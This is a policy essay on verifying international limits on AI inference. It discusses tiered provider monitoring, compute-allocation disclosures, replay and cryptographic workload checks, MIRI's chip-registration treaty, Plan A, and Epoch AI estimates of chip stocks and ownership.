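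This finding offers little support for the claim that states can't regulate phones and laptops. Harack and colleagues chose weapons because secrecy is probably most important there, and they acknowledge that other approaches might be reasonable for civilian devices. Gaming computers contain no military secrets, but they are hard to regulate because there are so many of them in private homes. The study leaves open how to treat the most powerful graphics cards, which an agreement might have to cover or restrict through hardware changes.

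The scheme for data centers also has a large gap, because it applies only to hardware the verifier knows about. The paper's partial answer is that the supply of chips is finite, so the more of them a state accounts for, the fewer remain for undeclared work. Secret chip production would weaken this check, although a country that spends heavily on its known factories has less money and fewer engineers for hidden ones.

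### Many sites can hold little of the volume

The number of places where inference could happen doesn't determine how much happens there, though people who argue from dispersion often infer one from the other. In an invented example, ten large sites have 100,000 H100e each and 10,000 small ones have 16 each. The small sites make up 99.9% of all sites but hold only 14% of the capacity, so an inspector could miss nearly every site and still see most of the computation. The real shares depend on who owns the chips. Large, busy sites also produce tokens more cheaply, which discourages dispersion.

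Ord's scenario also weakens the argument. If models need far more computation for each task, people who download them have to pay for it, and he expects this to make open-weight models less useful and less dangerous. Sixteen H100s that generate 2,650 tokens a second could complete about 229,000 tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each. At 100,000 tokens each, they could complete fewer than 2,300, and probably fewer still because longer tasks need larger caches. This would seriously limit someone who wants to run a huge number of agents, but it would hardly matter to someone who could use the whole cluster for one difficult problem.

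Copied weights are also less useful to an operator that needs a large data center. Harack and colleagues describe a possible rule under which monitored hardware would run only models that the verifier recognizes. Copies would still work elsewhere, but whoever used them would have to find enough unmonitored chips. Harack and colleagues doubt that states could enforce such a strict rule while so many people use open models, but they think governing some of the hardware may be worthwhile even where complete coverage is impossible. They make this point about modifying trained models, but it applies to inference too.

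The argument is therefore strong against a ban on running a particular published model and needs little more evidence, since thousands of people may have the file and a single server may be enough to run it. It is still weak against a ceiling on total capacity or on each provider's use. Its defenders have yet to show that a large share of capacity lies outside the sites a verifier could find, or would move there after an agreement, and that the models people could run there are good enough to replace the restricted ones.

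Finally, they have to show that the remaining capacity is enough to cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. In the invented example, the small sites together have 160,000 H100e. One person would need far less than that to get help with a pathogen, so a limit that did not cover those sites would offer little protection against that danger. If the agreement instead aimed to stop anyone from running millions of agents at once, the gap would matter only if an operator controlled thousands of those sites.

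## The case for monitoring large providers and accepting an unmonitored remainder

If it would take thousands of small clusters to cause the harm that worries the parties, an agreement can leave small clusters unmonitored. Inspectors would concentrate on the providers with the most chips, and the parties would accept that some inference goes unchecked. The difficulty is keeping the unmonitored remainder too small to cause that harm.

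In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. They add that an even higher threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical. To check smaller users, a verifier would have to intrude on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware, and would need more precise methods, because it is hard to distinguish a small violation from noise by random sampling. They think leaving smaller users unmonitored could be an advantage, since it limits government overreach, but they concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

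### Four tiers of checking

A regime built on this idea could sort providers into tiers by how much computing capacity they control. The arrangement below combines several proposals, and negotiators would have to set the boundaries between tiers.

| Provider | What it reports | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Largest providers | Every chip, and a log of every workload | Resident inspectors, helped by devices on the network and power supply |
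| Mid-sized clouds | Total chips and chip-hours by type of work, at regular intervals | An outside auditor, who re-runs a random sample and examines the largest jobs |
| Small clouds | The identity of customers who rent more than a set amount | A national regulator, which adds up each customer's rentals across clouds |
| Anyone below the floor | Nothing | Nobody |

Something like the top tier is already taking shape. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with ongoing access to internal systems much like an employee's. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the proposal. By December OpenAI had announced that it would allow embedded evaluators in some form, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #197*. The evaluators would judge safety rather than count chip-hours, but with that much access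 they could probably inspect workload records too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI law should cover large developers as whole entities, instead of particular models or uses. American law often regulates financial firms and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly. If duties attached to companies, a regulator would have less need to rewrite its rules for each new model.

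Developers don't always run their own models. Cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether the computing capacity these partners use to run the models should count as the developer's. An agreement could avoid counting it twice by requiring whoever operates the chips to report them and name the developer whose model they run.

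An auditor at a mid-sized cloud would have limited time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that inspectors pick out the jobs that use the most computing power and check what those are for.

A recent American rule shows how small clouds might identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that since November 2026 exporters have needed a license to supply a foreign data center where Chinese firms can use more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. If a data center doesn't answer questions about its customers, the US government treats it as potentially in violation. The rule is meant for export control, but it depends on who rents the chips, not what they run, so it is much less intrusive than a workload log.

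### What the largest companies would disclose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail what a large company could report. The paper proposes slowing AI research by moving computing power to other uses, including serving customers, so it does not aim to limit inference. But verifying an inference limit would require much the same records.

The company first logs all the chip-hours it uses in a database. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible for the job. For customer inference, the company also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used for training. It keeps the transcript too, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data. When the company's own staff or agents use a model, the entry links to any AI research jobs the model launched. For research jobs, the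 company also records the code and datasets.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers classify the workloads, mainly by whether they improve AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also serves safety, and they admit that a precise definition is hard to give. The company separately estimates how much hardware sat idle as spares, during downtime or in new racks.

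The example result is invented, but it shows the form a disclosure would take. In another version of the example, the company has shifted computing power away from capabilities research.

| Use of the company's computing power | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the exchanges feeding back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
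| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(Dean and Larsen don't list the 1% separately; it follows from their other figures. The 2% is in addition to the 19%, since otherwise the column would not add up to 100%.)

A reader of this disclosure could tell that the company spent at least 25% of its computing power on inference, but not how much it spent on inference in total. The example has no separate line for internal inference, such as the work of the company's own coding agents or the practice attempts a model generates during post-training. To check a ceiling on all inference, the verifier would therefore need a subtotal from the log as well as the published shares.

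The company might publish the shares every two weeks, along with its method, its rates for converting between chips, an estimate of its error, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used. Suppose the company had misclassified capabilities work that used 1% of its computing power as "other research". Before the shift, that work would make up a quarter of the category, and 30 independent draws from the category would miss it only about 0.02% of the time. After the shift, the category would be larger, and the chance of missing the work would rise to nearly 6%. Even if the work were drawn, the auditor would still have to recognize it as capabilities work from its description.

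Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation, where companies would face real liability for false figures.

Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to confirm both that the company used the computing power visible to the auditor as claimed and that it isn't using more that is hidden.

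Dean and Larsen do not think their baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They believe auditors could use additional measures to hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. No company has tested this estimate. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, the error at a company with a million H100e could be as large as 60,000 H100e, or 3,750 clusters of 16 H100s.

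The plan is also written for companies that answer to their own government and public. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from August 2026, recommends extending domestic limits internationally if that proves feasible. A rival state would then have to trust the figures, and it would be very unlikely to accept them from an auditor the company had hired.

### Checking a declared inference workload

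According to Baker and colleagues, such a state would need to confirm that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no large clusters are missing from the declaration. Searching for missing clusters is a separate task, but a verifier could check everything else on site.

The provider would first store the model's inputs and outputs, along with the exact version of the weights and the settings. For text, this takes little space. DeepSeek's servers handled 776 billion input and output tokens on the day for which it published figures. At four bytes per token, that is about 3.1 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Alibaba's much larger service would need 400 terabytes for every hundred trillion tokens, so a verifier might ask for weeks of records rather than years.

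The verifier could use cryptographic commitments, as in the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, to stop the provider from altering these records later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would compute and timestamp such commitments, in the form of hashes, for all traffic entering or leaving a data center. The provider would later have to show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic.

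The verifier would then re-run a random sample on a neutral cluster that releases only the result. Re-running an answer can be quicker than producing it because the cluster already has the complete text and can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill, whereas the original machine had to generate them one at a time.

An honest re-run may still give a different answer. Chips round off as they add long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the other requests in the batch, so the model's scores for possible next tokens can shift slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, the re-run may pick the other one, and everything after it can differ. A checker can avoid this by keeping the provider's tokens and measuring, at each position, how far the recorded token's score is from that of the token a trusted copy of the model would choose. Occasional near-ties are harmless,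 but many large gaps suggest a different model or altered settings.

The last step is to account for the cluster's whole capacity. Baker and colleagues propose that sensors, such as power meters, estimate how much computation the chips did, and that the verifier compare this total with what the declared jobs needed. DeepSeek's inference servers, for example, averaged 1,814 chips over the day, or about 43,500 chip-hours, and generated 168 billion tokens. Suppose the verifier's tests showed that each chip should produce 1,200 tokens a second (an invented rate). Generating the declared tokens would then take about 38,900 chip-hours, leaving 4,600 unexplained, equal to 194 chips working all day. The gap might have an innocent cause, such as small batches when demand was low, but the verifier would know its size and could ask for more records or a closer inspection.

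This comparison can't be exact. Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error, and list several parts of the method as unsolved, including how to predict a workload's power use. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better tools would allow them to restart.

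### How the checks have performed

Researchers have begun to test parts of this process, mostly to catch providers that save money by secretly replacing the model a customer pays for with a cheaper one. *DiFR* (2025) checks for this by asking a model questions with the randomness in word choice turned off and replaying the answers on a trusted copy. The paper reports a small case study of outside companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. It argues that spot checks can be enough, because a systematic fault will appear across randomly chosen answers.

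Customers can also check which model is answering them without access to its weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model by asking the same everyday question repeatedly and measuring how often each one-token answer comes back. A provider would find this pattern hard to fake without imitating the whole model. A regulator could use the method at small and mid-sized clouds by posing as an ordinary customer. The regulator would learn which model was answering but not how many copies were running.

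*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs instead of replay. The provider commits to the intermediate results of a calculation, and a random draw then decides which parts the provider must prove correct. In seven tests on small artificial models, the researchers tampered with the process, for example by removing part of a proof or altering the committed results, and the verification software rejected all seven attempts. The method also ran on a model with 70 billion weights, but each proof covered so few parts of the calculation that any particular part had at most a 1.86% chance of being included.

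Even that low coverage can catch frequent cheating. If a provider falsified one part of every answer, independent checks of 250 answers would catch it about 99% of the time. If it replaced the entire model, nearly every part would be wrong, and a single proof should usually be enough to detect it. As with any form of sampling, low coverage matters most when cheating is rare.

False alarms also become a problem at scale. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checks between rival states, expects verifiers to screen millions of workloads a day. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms even if everyone were honest. The draft warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. But the checks would deter less if a cheater could pass off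 every mismatch as a fault. The draft therefore recommends that the parties measure typical false alarms beforehand and agree on the stages of an investigation.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that with some replay methods, even a perfect match shows only that a model could have processed a text, because a provider could write the text some other way and compute matching evidence afterwards. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that an answer is correct while keeping the weights secret, has a similar limit, since its proof doesn't establish which chips did the computation. But producing the evidence afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference. A provider that used its chips for forbidden work and then invented a legitimate record would need enough computation for both, and the accounting of total capacity could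 reveal the excess.

Power measurements might help with that accounting if they can expose disguised workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this problem using recordings of the electric current that H200 chips draw, including some from training hidden inside declared inference.

### When a remainder is tolerable

The working draft on low-trust verification accepts evasion that is "too small to be consequential", provided that the verifier is very likely to catch anything larger. For the larger violations it relies on deterrence. A party that wants to stay hidden has reason to comply if

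chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

In the unmonitored tier the chance of being caught is close to zero, so deterrence does almost nothing there. Safety has to come from size instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the usual starting point, a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible, with every chip above it subject to verification. But someone could also combine many small clusters, or add them to capacity hidden inside monitored ones. The rule for a tolerable remainder is therefore

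U + E < D

U is the largest amount of unmonitored capacity that one party could assemble, and E is the largest amount that it could misuse at monitored sites without being noticed. D is the smallest amount of capacity that could do what the agreement is meant to prevent.

Suppose that a forbidden operation needs 50,000 H100e. A company declares 500,000 H100e, and the auditors' error is 6%, so E is 30,000. The company could also gather 500 unmonitored clusters of 16 H100e each, so U is 8,000. The total is 38,000, which is below 50,000, so the remainder is tolerable. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each kind of violation at half the overall threshold, because small violations in different places can add up. E would then have to stay below 25,000, and this company would fail.

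The result also changes if a government directs two such companies, because E doubles to 60,000 and exceeds D even without counting small clusters. The working draft assumes this worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. For an agreement between rival states, more accurate checks at the largest sites may therefore help more than lowering the floor. If auditors could reduce their error to 2%, the two companies could hide only 20,000 H100e, and the sum would fall to 28,000.

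D also shrinks as software and chips improve. If agentic inference per unit of arithmetic kept growing at the yearly rate in Epoch AI's figures, an operation that needs 50,000 H100e now would need about 28,000 a year later, and the single company in the example would break the rule without acquiring any more chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

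For some dangers, D may be a single server. In that case, no floor above one server could satisfy the inequality, however accurate the checks were elsewhere.

### Whether customers would move out of sight

Monitored providers might lose customers to unmonitored ones. This would not in itself break the rule, because U measures the capacity that someone could gather, whether or not it is in use. U grows only if small clouds buy more chips, and a cloud that buys enough of them moves into a higher tier. The tiers must therefore depend on current capacity rather than a fixed list of companies.

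A large customer could also divide its work among many small clouds. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. But one provider can't see what a customer rents from another, so the small clouds in this scheme would report their customers' identities to a regulator.

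Monitoring alone would give most customers little reason to leave large providers. The working draft's target is to keep the cost of monitoring below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, while SemiAnalysis found that a server of older chips costs about five times as much per token as a busy modern rack. A limit that forced providers to turn customers away would give those customers more reason to move, because they would be comparing the higher price with having no service.

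There is little evidence on where customers leaving monitored providers would go. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that revenue lost by restricted American laboratories would not necessarily go to Chinese ones, partly because China is short of chips. But customers do go elsewhere when rules block them. Chinese laboratories can obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, and ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. The rented chips were in much larger clusters than the chips made in China. Customers with large workloads went to other large data centers, which a regulator can find and question more easily than thousands of small ones.

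The scheme is weakest against a provider that grows past the floor and never declares that it has. Its customers would have no reason to report it, and the auditors at other companies would never see its logs. A verifier could notice the provider only if it knew who had bought the chips.

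## The case for registering chips instead of watching workloads

An operator can copy a model's weights in minutes and try to disguise what its computers are doing, but it can't manufacture its own advanced chips. Supporters of chip registration therefore want a verifier to track each chip from the factory to its destruction. The verifier would know where each chip was and who owned it before checking what it ran. It would also notice if a provider expanded without announcing it, because it would have tracked the new chips there.

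*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty based on registering chips, written by the MIRI team whose 16-chip threshold came up earlier. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty focuses mainly on training, but its register would also cover inference hardware, because the same chips do both.

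### From the factory to destruction

MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centers because many data centers don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Besides TSMC's dominance, Scher and colleagues note that probably only two or three plants run the process that makes most AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips need. China's growing domestic industry is a partial exception to this concentration.

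Under the draft, monitoring would start when a plant fabricates the chip and its memory, and would continue through assembly, sale and installation at a declared site. If inspectors couldn't monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the verifier certified its destruction, since someone might repair it.

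The verifier could then keep a running balance:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips certified as destroyed − chips at registered sites

Only a large gap would show that chips were missing, because a small one could come from small clusters that owners may legally keep outside the register.

The same records could support a cap on total computing capacity. The draft would let an executive council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement. If factories made 5 million H100e a year and each chip lasted four years (both invented figures), the world's stock would settle at 20 million H100e. This cap would apply whatever the chips ran, so it would limit inference as well as training.

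### What counts as one cluster

Parties would have to register every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers can carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

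The limits are 15,824 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A rack of 72 GB200 chips exceeds them, and so do three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Two such servers, with 16 chips in total, reach the limits but don't exceed them, so they would not need registration on their own.

Scher and colleagues chose these numbers to spare ordinary people while making forbidden training impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few homes have a 25-gigabit-per-second connection. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations of training and two years to reach 10^24, above which the draft bans training altogether. But the same chips could start answering inference requests on the day their owner switched them on.

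The draft's conditions for counting chips as one cluster also fit inference poorly. Suppose a provider puts 16 H100s at each of 200 sites and divides requests among them with a load balancer. The sites don't meet the first two conditions, because they are in different places and the text passing between them needs far less than 25 gigabits a second. They could still meet the third, which is that the chips perform a workload "together". The draft doesn't specify whether this covers replicas that share a load balancer but no data. If it does, the provider must register all 3,200 chips; otherwise it may not have to register any, although the draft forbids parties from splitting up existing clusters to avoid registration. An agreement that limited inference would have to settle this explicitly.

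### The memory limit of April 2026

The original definition counted only computing capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this left a loophole for training spread over many small groups of chips, each below the threshold. The draft already prohibited such training, but an operator caught with one group could deny that it belonged to a larger network.

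The post reviews research on distributed training and presents a simulator that estimates how well it would work at larger scales. The team then added the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and makes an evader use five times as many sites, which other countries would be more likely to notice. The estimate depends on extrapolating from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

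The memory limit may matter even more for inference. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The old definition would have let someone keep 16 H200s unregistered, with 2,256 gigabytes between them, but the new one allows at most nine, with 1,269 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so they would fit on 16 of the chips but not on nine. The memory limit therefore restricts which models an unregistered cluster can easily run, whereas a limit on arithmetic mainly restricts how fast it can run them.

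### What registered clusters may run

Owners would keep their registered chips and could still run existing models. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to shared facilities. A university with 64 H100s, for instance, would continue to own them, but its staff would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

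Scher and colleagues would watch workloads as well as chips, though mainly to tell training from inference. Under their draft, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without approval, but training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To enforce these rules, inspectors could measure power use, re-run declared workloads or restrict the connections between chips. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

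Scher and colleagues set no limit on the number of chips running inference, the number of replicas or the number of tokens produced. They explain that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, such as research toward superintelligence. They are unsure how hard it would be to monitor inference. Many companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough those checks are. They expect monitoring to become harder as models improve, and perhaps impossible.

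They could leave inference mostly alone because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. But they also write that an agreement must control inference once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, or that could automate much of AI research. Negotiators today would have to judge again whether such a model exists. Some governments already treat running a finished model as a danger in itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the United States temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism.

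### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a similar system as part of "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarizes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Chip factories would register with their government, accept inspections and sell only to licensed customers, who would need further permission to resell. Data centers would also have to register and show that they were secure against cyberattacks. Auditors from each country would inspect the other's factories and data centers.

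Plan A would restrict training less than MIRI's draft. Companies could keep developing and selling better models, but only in monitored data centers and below a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. Data centers that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them.

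The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all use of computing power but includes no procedures for making decisions. This would be a serious gap in a limit on inference. Both governments could use a register to see how many chips each had, but they would still need a way to agree on how many were too many and on when one government could switch off the other's chips.

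### The surveillance objection

Some critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten compares them with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and guard against theft, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would say they live in a surveillance state. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because chips are made in fewer factories, owned by larger companies. He guesses the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

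He acknowledges that enforcing a rule can also do harm. The American ban on cocaine led to police raids, street searches and drug cartels. He thinks this risk is small for chips because the rules apply to factories and large data centers, which most people never deal with.

The comparison works well for those businesses. It is less reassuring about users, because the medicine rules record what individual patients buy. A chip register would create a similar record only if it also covered who rented the chips or what they asked a model to do. Drug factories also don't have to admit inspectors from a rival state or install a switch that lets that state shut them down. Chip owners would have to trust both governments not to abuse these powers.

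Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse parts of their plan, including centralized hardware and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the current path is more dangerous because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. Only readers who share their view of where AI is heading will find this persuasive.

### Chips sold before the register began

Scher and colleagues would register existing chips as well as new ones, even though a register of only new chips would be simpler and new chips would soon outnumber old ones. Their reason is that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would require owners to report existing clusters and check the reports against several years of sales records from chip and server makers. They expect that even secret government projects bought most of their chips through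 channels that left a record. Governments could bring in smaller owners by buying their chips or offering cheap electricity at the shared facilities.

The draft's main text gives parties 120 days to register every covered cluster, but an appendix sets out a slower timetable:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to perform 10^24 operations of training | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
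| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, each registration deadline falls at about the time the cluster could finish a training run at the draft's limit. This makes sense for a rule about training, but a cluster of 50 H100s could serve users for nearly two years before it had to be registered.

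Some chips have no accurate sales record. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The AI Futures Project nevertheless estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, as Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten. The group still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, and its members had different intuitions about them, according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

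Even if the estimate is right, the last 1.5% could do a lot of inference. Suppose a state has 2 million H100e and hides 30,000 of them. At the rate calculated earlier for Kimi K2.6 (2,650 tokens a second from 16 H100s), the hidden chips could generate about 430 billion tokens a day, roughly two and a half times DeepSeek's output in February 2025. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state would need more than a decade to turn such a hidden stock into a decisive lead through self-improving AI, but it could immediately use the chips to run a model it already had.

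### Consumer processors

Neither plan would require a license for a phone or laptop. Alexander points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one. He also argues that linking many weak chips is very inefficient. The largest decentralized training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, governments could cap it with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI.

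This argument is much weaker for inference, because a device that can hold a whole model doesn't need to be linked to others. A chip redesigned to prevent training might also still run trained models well. A register of large clusters would miss inference on standalone devices, so it can limit inference only when the model is too large for one device or the volume requires many chips.

That boundary will move as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over training, a threshold of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead ban research that makes AI much more efficient, including research into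 better methods of inference. Such a ban would be far more intrusive for researchers than a register of chips.

### Knowing where a chip is and what it does

Even the location of a chip is hard to confirm from a distance. MIRI warns that a well-resourced owner could extract a chip's secret identifying key and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Owners could also refuse to install tracking software on older chips. Scher and colleagues think that secure remote monitoring probably needs another two to five years of development, plus time to build or refit the chips. Until then, inspectors would have to visit the hardware, which is why the draft would gather it into fewer places.

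The register could be more informative if manufacturers built chips that could run models but not train them, because the type of chip listed would then show that a site was doing inference. Existing inference chips don't provide this assurance. MIRI thinks a determined state might be able to train models on them, though inefficiently.

A register could support a ceiling on all AI chips fairly directly, and perhaps one day a separate ceiling on inference chips. It would be much less useful for a limit on each provider, because it lists the chips' owners rather than the companies renting them. Inspectors would still need workload records to check compliance with rules about particular models or uses, because a rack running an approved model for a hospital would have the same register entry as one running a stolen model for a criminal group.

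## How much inference capacity exists and who holds it

No international register of AI chips exists yet, so researchers estimate how many there are from what chip companies earn. Epoch AI has the most detailed public estimates. Its datasets on chip sales, owners and users build on one another, so an error in the sales figures carries over into the other two.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million of these were probably running. Both figures are already out of date. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate Epoch AI reports, cumulative sales will reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026. The breakdowns by owner and user are for the end of 2025.

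### From revenue to working chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips by splitting each company's reported revenue among chip types and dividing by estimated prices, so an error in the prices makes the count wrong. Epoch AI once found that its code had used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the number of chips too low.

Other chips are harder to count. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, so Broadcom's accounts give some idea of the volume. The figures for Amazon's Trainium depend on indirect evidence and are the least certain in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Most of the estimates in *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

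The next step is to convert the chips into H100e by comparing their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. But this conversion can be a poor measure of inference capacity. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20, which it designed for China under US export rules, does only about 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but reads its memory about 20% faster. A hall of H20s can therefore generate far more text than its H100e figure suggests.

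Chips also take time to install. If that takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but later that year it reported that installation took weeks. Early in 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 racks waited months because the racks overheated.

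Using a single average delay can also give a misleading estimate. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running almost immediately. Suppose the total stock of chips sold triples in a year to 20 million H100e. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would put 6.7 million in operation, but the true number would be 11.1 million, because a third of the chips sold that year would already be running.

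By these estimates, 4 to 8 million H100e were in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centers at the end of 2025, and inspectors who counted only working sites would have missed them. The sales total excludes chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold or delivered. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's total inventory at that time at $21 billion, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales.

### Who owns the chips

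Nvidia rarely names its customers, but it reports what share of its data-center revenue comes from the largest ones, usually about half. Epoch AI divides this share among companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. It attributes 21% of 2025 data-center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025. Nvidia also changes the group it reports on, sometimes leaving out Meta, so Epoch AI has to guess which companies a percentage covers.

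The largest buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, then

chips per dollar, compared with the market average = (1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

Buyers with half the market and a 10% discount get about 5.6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about who bought what.

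Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, counting the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any of the largest American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

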